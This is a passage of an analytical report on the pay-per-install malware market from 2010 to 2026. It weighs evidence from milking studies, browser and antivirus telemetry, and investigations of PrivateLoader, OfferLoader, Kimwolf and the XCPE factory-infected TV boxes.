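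That leaves Palevo, Zbot, FakeRean, Rustock, Opachki and Ertfor as the six families whose owners mainly exploited the computers directly. Even among these, not all clearly depended on purchases to grow. Abendan, writing for Trend Micro, described Palevo as a family of worms that are basically downloaders. Virut also spread by itself, according to the antivirus company Kaspersky, which classed it as a virus.

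Of the five families that the milkers missed, Conficker was a worm, so its owners had no need to buy installs. Koobface also spread by itself, yet SecureWorks had received it from InstallsCash, an earlier brand of LoaderAdv. A family's absence in August 2010 is therefore weak evidence that its owners never used the market. The owners of Buzus and AutoIt may have had infected computers to sell, since Rossow and colleagues tracked Buzus as a downloader and the infiltration study put AutoIt in the PPI category. Any of the five could also be among the 22 clusters that the team could not name.

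The ranking depends on who compiles it. Conficker was only eleventh on FireEye's list, but its variants took first, third and fourth place in Securelist's *Malicious programs detected on users' computers*, Kaspersky's ranking for June 2010. The leading variant was found on 304,259 computers. Seven of Kaspersky's first ten entries were worms or viruses, including Sality in second place, which is not on FireEye's list. Kaspersky ranked individual variants on computers that ran its antivirus software, so the two lists are not directly comparable. Still, the same test on Kaspersky's list would probably have made self-propagating malware look much more important.

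The finding counts malware families, so it does not show how most computers were infected. MIT Technology Review's *Most Malware Tied to 'Pay-Per-Install' Market* opened by suggesting that most infected PCs may have been infected through PPI. But the 12 families made up about 32 percent of FireEye's observations, and all 20 made up less than half. The owners of those 12 families also had other ways to infect computers. Securelist's *Kaspersky Security Bulletin*, a review of 2010, reported that the botnets of the year, including ZeuS (another name for Zbot), Bredolab and Mariposa (built with Palevo), had spread by every existing route.

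*Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up study by an overlapping team, measured this mixture by comparing malware from several sources, including web pages that attack a visitor's browser, email attachments, pirated software and the PPI market. The researchers found 32 families on the attacking web pages and 19 in the PPI market. Six of the 17 families with the most traffic to those pages also appeared in the PPI market, and these six drew about 61 percent of the traffic. The researchers concluded that no single source gives a representative sample.

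They also found that an owner could pay for infections outside the PPI market. Renting a server equipped to attack browsers cost from $50 for an hour to $500 for a month, though the client had to bring in the visitors. Some owners missing from the PPI data were therefore probably paying for infections in another way.

In a later summary, Caballero wrote that the 12 families "employed PPI services for their distribution". This fits the evidence better than "buy infections", because the milkers recorded what the services handed out, not who had paid for it. A majority of the families on one respected list were available from three services in a single month, which is still strong evidence that paid distribution was common, though not that it produced most infections.

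### What milking cannot show

Milking does not measure how many computers a client's program was installed on. The team downloaded Rustock 61,017 times in August and Zbot 3,684 times, but these counts depend on how often the milkers contacted the services and how many addresses served each program. LoaderAdv, for example, had three addresses that served only Rustock. The milkers would have recorded the same count whether LoaderAdv installed Rustock on a hundred computers that month or a hundred thousand.

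The researchers also recorded no payments. The client prices in the study came from three other sellers' websites, and the only known rates for the four services are those Earning4u offered its affiliates. So the study cannot show whether Securitysuite's owners paid the advertised price for European computers, or whether regular customers like Rustock's operators got a discount.

The four services were also only part of the market. Rossow and colleagues identified 23 downloaders in samples collected between February 2010 and February 2012, and believed that many had never been documented. At least 11 had operated for a year or more. Not all 23 belonged to PPI services, so the number of services is unknown, but clients had many more than four to choose from. The team that infiltrated the four services looked for targets on forums that recruit affiliates, so it missed direct services, which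 infect computers themselves.

The milkers may also have missed programs that a service reserved for certain kinds of computer, because they varied the country but did not imitate many different victims. For *Shedding Light on the Targeted Victim Profiles of Malicious Downloaders* (2022), Labrèche, Mariconti and Stringhini ran downloaders 151,189 times over 12 months on virtual machines with different settings. Some downloaders installed certain malware more often on machines with a particular operating system, keyboard layout or set of stored browser data. If services in 2010 were equally selective, a milker would have collected only part of what they offered.

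Finally, a milker imitates an already infected computer that nobody ever cleans, so it cannot record how an affiliate gets in, when an owner notices or how long a client's program survives.

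## What telemetry from users' computers shows

A milker records what a PPI service hands out, but it cannot count the people who receive it. Browser makers and antivirus companies can count some of them, because their software runs on millions of computers and reports what those computers download so the companies can judge whether files are safe. Security researchers call these reports telemetry.

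Two studies presented at the same conference in August 2016 used telemetry to measure PPI on Windows, one with Google's data and the other with Symantec's. Both covered commercial PPI, the bundling trade that nominally asks for the user's consent. Its files are easier to recognise than those of the underground trade, because most unwanted programs carry a digital signature naming a company, while malware rarely does and changes its files constantly. Kotzias and colleagues, who used the Symantec data, wrote that to rank malware families by the number of computers reached, they would have had to classify millions of files they did not have.

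### Google's warnings

Thomas and colleagues tracked four of the largest commercial networks, Amonetize, InstallMonetizer, OpenCandy and Outbrowse, for a year from January 2015, using programs that requested each network's current offers every hour. The networks distributed about 160 software families in a typical week, and at least one antivirus product flagged 59 percent of them.

To measure how many people these offers reached, the researchers used data from Safe Browsing, the Google service that warns Chrome and Firefox users about dangerous pages and files. When someone downloads a program from an untrusted source, the browser sends Google the file's fingerprint and web address to check whether it is dangerous. Google also had records of how millions of programs behaved when run. The researchers searched these records for the requests that each network's downloader makes and identified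 1.5 million files belonging to the four networks. Between June 2015 and January 2016, users downloaded these files an average of 3.5 million times a week, although the volume seemed to be falling.

That is about seven times the weekly installs that the underground seller Installs Market claimed in early 2010, though not every download leads to an install. The download count is also a lower bound, because Google's collection did not contain every file and some networks changed their files quickly. Half of Outbrowse's download pages lasted no more than 45 minutes.

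The better-known figure from the study covers the whole industry and counts warnings:

| Weekly average, June 2015 to January 2016 | Unwanted software | Malware | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about a download | 35 million | 13.5 million | 2.6 |
| Full-page warnings about a website | 28 million | 9 million | 3.1 |
| Total | 63 million | 22.5 million | 2.8 |

The 35 million weekly download warnings are a better measure of attempts to download unwanted software than the total of over 60 million "download attempts" in the paper's abstract. That total includes 28 million warnings that appeared when a user opened a web page, before any download had begun.

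They are still ten times the 3.5 million downloads traced to the four networks. Other networks and missing files account for some of the gap. The rest may come from the warning system, which started with three million known PPI downloaders and then also flagged the websites that hosted them, the pages that led to those sites and related files. It caught far more this way, but Google could no longer tell which network a file came from, and some of the files may have had nothing to do with PPI. The true number of PPI downloads is therefore uncertain by a factor of perhaps ten.

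A warning also marks a download that Google tried to stop. Users who heeded it did not get infected, and the affiliate presumably earned nothing from them. One person could trigger several warnings in a week. The comparison with malware has the same weakness, since it measures how often people encountered each kind of software and is weak evidence of how many computers ended up with it.

The warnings do show where affiliates found their victims. India accounted for 8.2 percent, Brazil for 7.2, Vietnam for 6.4 and the United States for 6.2. The researchers found no correlation between a country's share of warnings and the price of an install there. If every warning had been a paid install, the American ones would have earned affiliates more than twice as much as those from the other nine countries in the top ten combined. Affiliates evidently sent the downloader to whoever visited, including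 people whose installs paid only six cents. This supports the view that US installs were expensive mainly because of demand.

Telemetry, unlike milking, also records how people reached the downloader. Many of the most visited pages that led to it offered free software, video games, file sharing or online video. The 1.5 million files came from only about 2,500 affiliate accounts, and some affiliates probably had accounts with more than one network.

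### Programs found on the computers

To measure programs that got past the warnings, Thomas and colleagues used reports from the Chrome Cleanup Tool, which people could run to find and remove unwanted software. In a year, the tool found tens of millions of unwanted installations. The researchers ran the programs they had milked from the four networks, then used the tool to see which families it recognised. The networks offered 14 of the 15 families that the tool found most often on users' computers. Those 14 made up 65 percent of all the unwanted installations it found.

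The tool could not detect how a program had arrived, so PPI did not necessarily deliver 65 percent of the installations. The largest family, Conduit, accounted for 20.9 percent, and it also came preinstalled on some Lenovo computers in 2014. Other installations may have come from deceptive advertisements that led straight to the program. The finding that 12 of the top 20 malware families were available from PPI services had the same weakness. The Google result is stronger in one respect, because it includes a measure of how common each family was on real computers.

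The total is less reliable than the ranking. The tool sent no identifier for the computer, so if it failed to remove a program and the user ran the tool again, the same installation counted twice. People who chose to run it had probably also noticed that something was wrong.

### Who installed what, in Symantec's records

Kotzias and colleagues could go further because some of Symantec's records list both a new file and the program that put it there. The data came from 3.9 million Windows computers between January 2013 and July 2014, all owned by customers who had agreed to share their data. On 2.1 million of the computers, or 54 percent, the researchers found software from a company they classed as a maker of PUP.

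They called this a lower bound because they counted only signed files. Just 58 percent of the programs that Thomas and colleagues collected were signed. But their definition of a PUP maker raises the figure. A company qualified if at least four antivirus products flagged more than 5 percent of its files, and a computer with any of its programs then counted towards the 54 percent. BitTorrent, which makes a popular file-sharing program, was on the list, so a computer with that program and no adware would have been among the 2.1 million.

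The most widespread PUP maker was Perion Network, an Israeli PPI service that had taken over Conduit's business. Its software was on a million of the computers, and it ranked fifteenth among all software companies, ahead of NVIDIA. Symantec had about 8 percent of the antivirus market, and the sample covered one in 16 of its customers who shared data, or roughly one computer in 200 overall. From this, the researchers estimated that each of the 20 largest PUP makers had software on 10 to 100 million computers worldwide, though they said the estimate was rough.

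To find the PPI services, they drew a map of which companies' programs installed which others. A PPI service should appear as both a heavy installer of other companies' software and a program that many others install. This test produced 49 candidates. After checking websites and forums by hand, the team settled on 24 services, including two that the test had missed. It then sorted 40.1 million downloads of PUP by the program responsible:

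| Program that fetched the PUP | Downloads | Share of all 40.1 million | Share of the 28.6 million with a signed installer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned program | 11.5 million | 29% | Not counted |
| Web browser or other benign program | 7.4 million | 18% | 26% |
| One of the 24 PPI services | 7.3 million | 18% | 26% |
| Company with its own affiliate programme | 5.5 million | 14% | 19% |
| Other PUP | 8.4 million | 21% | 29% |

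The paper's main finding, that PPI services distributed over a quarter of PUP, is based on the last column, which leaves out unsigned installers. With them included, the share is at least 18 percent, and it would be 47 percent if all of them had belonged to PPI services. Some of them probably did. InstallMonetizer, one of the four networks in the Google study, is not among the 24 services, and only 8 percent of its files were signed.

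The figure of a quarter probably understates the role of PPI for another reason. When a user downloads a free media player wrapped in a PPI installer, the wrapper counts as PUP but is recorded as a browser download. Only the programs that the wrapper then fetches count towards the PPI service. If one of those programs fetches more a week later, the new ones count as "other PUP".

The paper also reports that other PUP performed 65 percent of PUP downloads, but its own counts give 74 percent of the downloads with a signed installer. The paper seems to divide the number of downloads by benign programs, 7.4 million, by the wrong total. By either figure, most unwanted software arrived through unwanted software already on the computer, much as it did when Caballero and colleagues ran a single LoaderAdv file.

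These shares are based on about 1 percent of the data. Symantec's collection held eight billion events involving PUP, but only 90 million of them included the name of the installing program. If those records came mostly from certain kinds of installer, the true share of PPI could be much higher or lower.

### Android phones

Four years later Kotzias and colleagues studied unwanted apps (malware and PUP) on 12 million Android devices, using a large security vendor's records from June to September 2019. They found at least one unwanted app on 18 percent of the devices, or 10 to 24 percent depending on how many antivirus products had to flag an app for it to count. They estimated that PPI accounted for only 0.1 to 4 percent of unwanted installs.

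The 0.1 percent comes from two commercial services the researchers could identify, ironSource and Digital Turbine. The upper limit assumes that every installing app whose purpose they could not establish was working for a PPI service. By the paper's own method, this limit may be too high, because those apps made nearly 4 percent of all installs but less than half a percent of the unwanted ones in the same table.

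The estimate may also be too low, because it leaves out apps that phone makers and carriers preinstall for no clear reason. This "bloatware" made up 6 percent of unwanted installs, and the researchers thought advertisers were probably paying for it. If so, paid distribution accounted for at least 6 percent of unwanted installs, still far below the Windows figure.

Most of the difference between Windows and Android comes from how people get software. Windows users in 2013 downloaded free programs from many websites, and affiliates could wrap those programs in installers that added unwanted software. In the 2019 Android data, Google's Play market delivered 87 percent of all app installs and 67 percent of unwanted ones, so Android users had little reason to visit an affiliate's download site.

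Android also restricts which apps may install others. An ordinary app needs the user's permission to act as an installer, and the user must then approve each install. Only apps with special system privileges can install others silently, and those generally come from the phone maker. IronSource and Digital Turbine therefore made deals with makers and carriers to put their installers on new phones.

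The two services also seem to have been choosier about their clients than their Windows counterparts. They mostly distributed well-known apps such as Netflix, Facebook and Candy Crush. On average, 0.3 percent of the apps that ironSource's installers delivered were unwanted, while the paper gives a figure of 81 percent for the company's Windows service. The comparison is inexact because the 81 percent, which comes from the Symantec study, is the share of ironSource's own signed files that antivirus products flagged, not the share of unwanted programs among those it installed for others.

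These records may also miss part of the Android trade, because they name the app that performed the install. If an advertiser pays for an install and the user completes it in the Play market, the records show Play as the installer. The researchers had a list of 59 apps that pay people to install other apps, but none of the 59 performed an install in the data, possibly because they were sending their users to Play.

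### The dispute over shared distributors

If commercial services also carried malware, their prices and volumes would be good evidence about the criminal market. Kotzias and colleagues searched the Symantec records for 70 known malware families and found only 5,586 cases in which PUP had downloaded one of them. PPI services were responsible for about a third of these. Perion's software, for example, had downloaded the password stealer Zbot. Malware downloaded PUP about 11,000 times, or 0.03 percent of all PUP downloads, and three families accounted for most of those downloads. The researchers concluded that PUP and malware distribution were largely separate.

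They suggested that the commercial services avoided malware to protect their standing with security companies. Malware owners also had little reason to use these services, since a silent install could cost a tenth as much.

Kwon, Srinivas and colleagues (2016), in *Catching Worms, Trojan Horses and PUPs*, reached the opposite conclusion from records of 1.9 million computers in 2013. Their system, Beewolf, looked for groups of downloaders that repeatedly fetched files from the same web domains within three days of one another, rather than tracking who had installed what. Such coordination suggests that someone was controlling the downloaders remotely. Beewolf then labelled each group by what the group delivered. Of 9,103 downloaders in such groups, 3,345, or 36.7 percent, belonged to both a malware group and a PUP group.

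Kwon and colleagues gave reasons why the two 2016 studies of commercial PPI had missed this. Those studies counted direct downloads, so they would miss a link between two distributors that shared servers but never installed each other's programs. A company could also sign its adware and leave its malware unsigned. In the groups linked to Somoto, one of the 24 PPI services, about nine in ten downloaders had no valid signature. The 70 malware families also left out trojans that antivirus products had given only a generic name, and Google's milkers had seen only what the networks offered in the United States.

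These are fair objections, but the 36.7 percent depends heavily on the labels. A whole group was labeled malware if just one of its downloaders had fetched one known malware file. As a result, 1,228 known malware files were enough to label 83 percent of the 127,495 groups as malware, and a PUP downloader was very likely to be in one of them. Of the 3,345 downloaders in both kinds of group, only 100 had fetched known malware themselves. The rest had fetched other files from the same places at about the same time. Some of those files may also have been malware, since 83 percent of the files in the data had never been submitted to the scanning service that the team used.

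The Symantec count is almost certainly too low, then, but even a hundredfold undercount would not change the conclusion about what commercial services sold. PUP would still have downloaded malware only once for every 38 times it downloaded more PUP. Beewolf's result is better evidence that some distributors shared servers, or perhaps owners, than that a malware owner could routinely buy installs from a commercial service.

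The overlap between malware and PUP in the Android study may be further evidence of a connection. Malware was found on 1.4 million devices and PUP on 1.3 million, and 490,000 had both, more than three times as many as one would expect if the two were unrelated. Shared distributors could explain this, but so could owners who install apps from risky sources.

### Whose computers, and when

Each company sees only its own users. Google's figures cover people who used browsers with Safe Browsing, and Symantec's cover a sample of its customers. The Android data came mainly from North America, Europe, India and Japan, with few devices from China, Indonesia or Nigeria.

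The Symantec sample may have missed some PPI installs because it came from computers running Symantec's antivirus software. Thomas and colleagues found that a fifth of the offers they collected in 2015 included a check that stopped the install on computers running certain antivirus products, and Symantec's was among those most often listed. If services did the same in 2013, they installed less software on the computers in the sample than on unprotected ones.

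All of these measurements date from 2013 to 2019. Download volumes for the four networks already seemed to be falling by late 2015, and Thomas and colleagues cautioned that the networks' behaviour might have changed after their study ended. There is no good reason to think that PPI still delivers a quarter of unwanted Windows software in 2026.

Telemetry gives no comparable share for the underground services in any year. Neither the Google nor the Symantec study measured how long unwanted software stayed on a computer, so neither shows how many replacements a client had to buy. Symantec's 54 percent includes computers where a program lasted a day as well as those where it lasted a year.

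## Investigations of services active from 2021 to 2026

Most public knowledge of the underground trade since 2020 comes from security companies that followed one operation at a time. Their reports can be detailed enough to include the labels in a service's code, but each covers only what one company happened to see, often because criminals had attacked its customers. The companies also sell protection against the malware they write about. Their reports are good evidence that an arrangement exists and of how it works, but poor evidence of how common it is.

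### PrivateLoader and ruzki

Hammou (2022), an engineer at the security company Intel 471, said in the conference talk *PrivateLoader* that the company noticed the downloader PrivateLoader in late July 2021 because a single run installed so many programs. Intel 471's written report, also titled *PrivateLoader* (2022), dates the downloader's first use to May 2021 or earlier. Victims looking for pirated software found a website that offered a "cracked" copy of a well-known program and downloaded a password-protected archive, whose installer ran PrivateLoader and several other pieces of malware. When Intel 471 searched for a cracked copy of the antivirus program Malwarebytes, two such sites were the fourth and fifth results.

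The servers that controlled PrivateLoader also hosted the operators' administration panel, and Intel 471 worked out most of the panel's functions from the script behind it. Users could add a link to a program, choose the countries where it should go, and see total and unique installs for each link. They could also limit a program to computers of a certain category. Hammou explained that PrivateLoader searched each computer for cryptocurrency wallets and for saved logins to banks and shops, and that the operators could install a program only where it found them. Clients could therefore ask for computers with such wallets or logins, whereas clients in 2010 mostly chose by country.

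Intel 471 tracked PrivateLoader by repeatedly requesting files from it from various countries. The families with the most distinct files were Smokeloader, itself a loader, and the password stealers Redline and Vidar. The security company Bitsight began tracking the service in July 2022, and Tavares, in *Tracking PrivateLoader*, identified 30 families among more than 2,000 files, with Redline by far the most common. Repacking inflates these counts, so the families with the most files may not have infected the most computers.

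Some clients used the service only briefly. On 31 October 2021 it began sending the banking trojan Kronos to computers in Europe, and it stopped the next day. On 1 November it delivered three more banking trojans, Danabot, Dridex and Trickbot, often bundled together. Intel 471 inferred that a single client was probably behind all of them and was testing the service. Danabot returned for one day on 14 November, and from late February 2022 the service distributed a newer version of it under a different affiliate identifier, so at least one client may have been satisfied with the service.

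PPI services generally advise clients against installing ransomware, because it makes the computer unusable and the service can't sell it again. Clients evidently did not have to follow this advice. Intel 471 detected ransomware only in the early November deliveries, but Tavares listed the ransomware STOP among the families of summer 2022, and Pernet listed Djvu, a ransomware strain, in the campaigns of that September.

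In February 2022 Intel 471 could not identify the service behind PrivateLoader. Seven months later Sekoia tied it to ruzki, the service that asked $1,000 for a thousand US installs. Ruzki gave its subscribers a web address for tracking their installs, which they revealed in conversations on social networks. The address matched a PrivateLoader control server. Many copies of Redline that PrivateLoader delivered also carried labels such as "ruzki9" and "3108_RUZKI", perhaps so that the thief could tell which supplier had produced which passwords. The Hacker News' *PrivateLoader and Ruzki Pay-Per-Install Services* (2022) adds two weaker grounds for the link, that both operations started in May 2021 and that ruzki's operator wrote of "our loader" on Telegram.

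The statistics address is the strongest of this evidence. The statistics had to come from the downloader's reports, so whoever ran the statistics had access to PrivateLoader's server. A large reseller might also have had that access, but Sekoia concluded with high confidence that ruzki owned the loader.

Ruzki later closed. By early 2024 another Russian service, InstallsKey, was using the same loader, PrivateLoader, according to Tavares's *Hunting PrivateLoader*. Ruzki's operators may have changed brands, as LoaderAdv's did several times, or passed the loader to someone else. CrowdStrike's *Hermit Spider* attributes PrivateLoader and the password stealer RisePro to one developer and operator, active since at least May 2021, which makes a change of brand the likelier explanation.

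Ruzki advertised up to 20,000 installs a day at its launch. Pernet relayed a figure of 800 affiliates, or "webmasters", for May 2021, which probably also came from ruzki. Together, the two figures imply about 25 installs a day per affiliate. Tavares cited outside research that put PrivateLoader's infections in 2023 at more than a million, or nearly 3,300 a day, about a sixth of what ruzki had claimed.

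The two figures could both be true, since they come from different years and different brands, and "up to 20,000" is a maximum. They may also count different things. A service that infects 3,300 computers and sells each one to six clients has made about 19,800 installs. For early 2024, Tavares gave a rate of about 5,000 infections a day, based on a post by the same outside researcher and an advertisement from InstallsKey, so this figure also relies partly on a seller's claim.

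Many of these computers were in countries where installs are cheap. India had 21 percent of the infections in Bitsight's partial view in July 2022, and Brazil had 16 percent. Tavares suggested this was because piracy is more common in emerging markets. If the sample is representative, a client who bought ruzki's worldwide mix could expect more than a third of the computers to be in those two countries.

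### CL-CRI-1171 and its "offers"

In April 2026, users at two unrelated organisations downloaded doctored programs about a week apart, one a Bluetooth driver and the other WinDirStat, a disk-usage viewer. Both programs ran the same unnamed loader, which delivered the same three pieces of malware each time. Unit 42 investigated why, although the loader looked generic enough for an analyst to dismiss it as adware.

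One of the three programs was a backdoor for Windows and macOS, the second routed other people's traffic through the victim's computer, and the third altered search results in the Chrome browser to earn advertising money. Two had never been publicly reported. The researchers traced the loader's servers and found more than 200 host names that followed one naming pattern and more than 10,000 distinct copies of the loader. They concluded that the group, which they track as CL-CRI-1171, had run a PPI market for at least two years.

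Unit 42 learned how the group found victims from its links, which contained encoded details of each visitor's computer and the search that had brought the visitor there. It decoded hundreds of these records and found the titles of YouTube videos among the searches. The titles led to eleven channels with hundreds of thousands of subscribers in total. Their videos gave real advice on making games run faster and directed viewers to a malicious "optimization pack". YouTube closed the channels when Unit 42 reported them. The group also reached company computers, including some in government and critical infrastructure, through search results for free software.

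Subscriber counts and the number of distinct copies of the loader are both poor measures of infections. One channel had 18,700 subscribers, but Unit 42's screenshot of one of its videos shows 168 views. Copies could far outnumber victims, because a service may alter the file for each request, as Zlob did, but a single copy could also have infected many machines. Unit 42 attributed hundreds of infections to the two routes, which is probably a large undercount because the group's servers sent automated scanners a harmless page instead of the malware.

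Unit 42 named the loader OfferLoader because its programmers called each slot for a client's program an "offer". The code tracked which offers ran, which failed and which were apparently already on the computer. Commercial PPI companies also used "offer" for the software in their bundles, and their installers skipped programs that were already present too. OfferLoader works as an ordinary installer, made with a legitimate packaging tool. Its programmers may have learned the business in the commercial trade or simply copied it. Kotzias and colleagues found that the two trades were largely separate in 2013 and 2014, but that is weak evidence on whether methods passed between them.

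Unit 42 published no advertisement, price or payment for this service, so its description of a market is an inference. The two installers carried different affiliate numbers, 2855 and 3075, and each of the three programs used its own control servers, but one owner could still have run all three. An infection in June 2026 is better evidence of a market, because the same loader delivered two quite different programs, GCleaner and Socks5Systemz. In 2022, Hammou had cited GCleaner as an example of a PPI service that bought installs from another, PrivateLoader. If the same people still ran GCleaner in 2026, they had switched suppliers or added one.

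The Chrome hijacker also reported each successful or failed install to its own tracker. This would let its owner check the service's bill against an independent count, which the affiliates who complained of "shaving" in 2009 could not do.

### Kimwolf, which sold installs

The operators of Kimwolf, a botnet of Android devices, found victims themselves instead of paying others per install, and sold installs on the machines they controlled. The Chinese security group QiAnXin XLab described the botnet in December 2025 and put it at more than 1.8 million devices, mostly cheap TV boxes and tablets, according to ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025). A month later, The Hacker News reported a count of more than 2 million from the security company Synthient.

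The Kimwolf botnet spread through residential proxy networks, which sell the use of home internet connections so that a customer's traffic appears to come from a household. The connections belong to devices that run the proxy company's software, often without the owner's knowledge. Kimwolf's operators sent scans through those devices into their home networks to find Android devices that accepted commands without a password. About two thirds of the devices in the botnet had this weakness. Researchers suspected that many of them had left the factory with proxy software installed.

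Proxy access costs money too, but its price does not depend on how many computers the customer infects. Once Kimwolf's operators had access to a home network, infecting each additional vulnerable device on it cost them almost nothing. Kimwolf's growth therefore depended, like a worm's, on the number of such devices within reach. It was not a worm in the usual sense, because its operators scanned for devices from their own infrastructure. But they also installed proxy software on the devices they captured, which may have opened more homes to the same kind of scan. How much of the growth came from this is unknown.

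Synthient listed three sources of income: app installs, proxy bandwidth, and attacks that flood a target with traffic. Unlimited bandwidth was offered for as little as $1,400 a month, but the price of an install was not made public. Jeanson Ancheta ran much the same business twenty years earlier.

The two companies' device counts are similar, which makes both more credible. Synthient also saw about 12 million internet addresses a week. Home connections often change address, so counting each address as a device would have overstated the botnet's size sixfold.

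The route depended on the proxy companies. On 27 December 2025 IPIDEA, whose network Kimwolf had used as late as that month, blocked access to its devices' local networks. In January Google and its partners disrupted IPIDEA itself, as SecurityBrief Asia's *Google disrupts IPIDEA's global hijacked device network* (2026) recounts. Other proxy networks had the same weakness. Google pointed to reports that criminals had used one called NetNut to infect devices with variants of Mirai, a family of malware that floods targets with traffic.

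### XCPE and infection at the factory

NetNut's software was also on Android set-top boxes that were sold with a backdoor, XCPE, already installed. On 2 November 2026 Google announced that it and its partners had dismantled the XCPE botnet of more than 1.3 million boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* concludes with high confidence that the manufacturer, Videostrong Technology of Shenzhen, built the backdoor on purpose and ran it for profit.

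Google calls the buyers "affiliates", but the trade would usually call them clients. They supplied programs, and Videostrong loaded them onto the boxes and charged for access. Some programs faked views of advertisements, and others sold the household's internet connection through proxy networks. Two, Moyu and Spirit, were backdoors that installed further malware, so some clients were probably reselling access to the boxes. Google did not publish Videostrong's terms. Videostrong may have charged for each box, taken a share of the income or rented out access by the month, so "pay-per-install" describes the service well but perhaps not how clients paid for it.

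In an ordinary PPI sale, somebody has to find and deceive the owner of each computer, but Videostrong's victims bought the infected device in a shop and connected it to the internet themselves. Videostrong had no affiliates to pay or traffic to buy, and once the firmware existed, each additional infection cost almost nothing. The supply of installs depended on how many boxes the company could sell. The deals that ironSource and Digital Turbine made with phone makers and carriers were an open version of this arrangement.

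Installs made at the factory also last longer. The backdoor sat in the firmware with system privileges, and if the owner deleted it, it came back at the next restart. A client who wanted to keep 10,000 computers infected would have to buy about 333 replacements a day if each infection lasted 30 days, but only five or six a day if the computers were TV boxes that stayed in use for five years and were never cleaned. These lifetimes are invented, and a client's own program might disappear sooner than the backdoor, but the difference in running cost could easily be that large.

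Cybernews' *Certified Android TV maker Videostrong backdoored its own devices* reported that Synthient independently examined a Mecool box from the previous year, found the malware already installed, and linked about 180 more model names to the campaign. Synthient called the figure of 1.3 million conservative. Most of the machines were TV boxes, but Google also found the backdoor on karaoke machines, advertising screens and telehealth devices.

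Factory infection had been reported before. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) describes more than 10 million uncertified devices that criminals had infected with pre-installed malware. Uncertified devices run Android without Google's approval or its security protections. Videostrong's boxes, however, had passed Google's tests, because the company hid the malicious part until after a box's first start. A buyer who had followed the usual advice to choose a certified device could still have bought one.

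Google's action had several parts:

- It took legal action against the domains and servers that Videostrong used to control the boxes and install programs.
- It did the same to the control domains of more than a dozen malware families that clients had placed on the boxes.
- It banned Videostrong, and any future subsidiary, from making certified Android devices or supplying software to other certified makers.
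- It tightened its checks on the firmware of certified TV devices.

The second measure affected many devices besides the boxes, because the clients also distributed their programs in other ways. Google estimated that it cut the clients off from at least 10 million more devices. Some coverage, including Infosecurity Magazine's *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet*, wrongly applied this estimate to XCPE's own devices.

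Seizing a server stops the orders but leaves the backdoor in the firmware. Synthient advised owners to throw the boxes away. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the operators had also begun installing programs that write themselves into the protected part of the system, which makes them even harder to remove. Google warned that operators quickly move to new loaders when they lose one. iTnews' *Chinese Videostrong botnet hit Android TV boxes in Australia* noted that Videostrong had rebuilt its malware in late 2024, possibly in response to Google's earlier moves against BadBox.

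### Claims, counts and the market of 2010

| Operation and date | Seller's claim | Investigators' count or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ruzki, 2021 (Pernet) | Up to 20,000 installs a day, probably also the 800 affiliates | None |
| PrivateLoader, 2023 (Tavares) | None | More than 1 million computers, nearly 3,300 a day |
| PrivateLoader, early 2024 (Tavares) | An InstallsKey advertisement pointing to about 5,000 a day | About 5,000 a day, from a researcher's post |
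| CL-CRI-1171, to mid-2026 (Unit 42) | None | Hundreds of infections, more than 10,000 copies of the loader |
| Kimwolf, December 2025 and January 2026 (ThaiCERT, The Hacker News) | None | 1.8 million devices (XLab), more than 2 million (Synthient) |
| XCPE, October 2026 (Google Threat Intelligence Group) | None | More than 1.3 million boxes, and an estimated 10 million other devices cut off |

The counts aren't directly comparable, because PrivateLoader's figures are new infections per day, while those for Kimwolf and XCPE are totals. They also can't show whether the market has grown since 2010. Installs Market's chart showed about twenty times as many installs a day as researchers attributed to PrivateLoader in 2023, but the older number is a seller's claim and the newer one is an outside estimate. The case of ruzki suggests that these two kinds of figures can differ several-fold for a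 single loader.

The organisation of the trade has changed less. PrivateLoader and OfferLoader both reached people looking for free software, much as affiliates did on file-sharing networks in 2009. OfferLoader still identifies each affiliate by number, and services still buy from one another. More programs may now arrive on each infected computer, since Caballero and colleagues saw a dozen arrive on one and Hammou spoke of tens to hundreds.

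Buyers use the computers for different purposes. Spam and fake antivirus software were prominent in 2010, while PrivateLoader's clients mostly stole passwords. Kimwolf and Videostrong's clients made money from household internet connections. A proxy company, like a spam sender, mainly needs an internet address, but it can rent the same address to a new customer every day.

The infected machines now include TV boxes and karaoke machines. The owner of a Windows computer crowded with malware could clean it, but few people run antivirus software on these devices, and Videostrong's backdoor survives deletion. The seller therefore has much less reason to limit how many clients it puts on each device.

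## Bought installs in botnet growth and after takedowns

Recent investigations have mostly focused on sellers of installs. Buyers are harder to study because a botmaster's orders and payments are in private accounts. The best evidence about a buyer comes from Cutwail, a spam botnet whose servers researchers obtained in August 2010, the month that Caballero and colleagues analysed most closely.

### Cutwail's servers

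In *The Underground Economy of Spam*, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues describe identifying 30 servers that controlled Cutwail's bots and asking the hosting companies to shut them down. The companies closed more than 20 and gave the researchers access to 16, which held the botnet's source code and 24 databases about its bots and spam campaigns. On average, 121,336 internet addresses were online each day, and 2.54 million appeared over the whole period.

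Cutwail usually reached computers through a loader called Pushdo. Only one of the servers ran both programs, so the researchers inferred that most Cutwail botmasters paid other groups per install, mainly Pushdo's operators but also those of other botnets such as Butterfly. This evidence is indirect, since one group could run the two programs on separate servers. But Caballero and colleagues received Pushdo through a LoaderAdv downloader, so some of these computers had probably passed through another service before Cutwail was installed on them. The Butterfly kit, which antivirus companies called Palevo, spreads as a worm, so some of the computers that Cutwail's botmasters bought may have first been infected that way.

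The researchers estimated the spending on installs from prices on Spamdot.biz, a private forum for spammers that they had copied. They reported no record of the payments themselves. New members needed referrals and moderators banned cheats, so the forum's prices are probably closer to what buyers paid than the rates on a service's own website. A thousand installs cost about $13 in Asia, $35 in Europe and $125 in the United States, with discounts for large orders. The price also depended on whether the computer carried anyone else's malware.

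From this, the researchers estimated that Cutwail's operators may have paid $1,500 to $15,000 "on a recurring basis", but they did not say how often. The range matches the cost of buying 121,336 installs once, which is $1,577 at the Asian price and $15,167 at the US price. The yearly cost therefore depends on how long a bot lasted.

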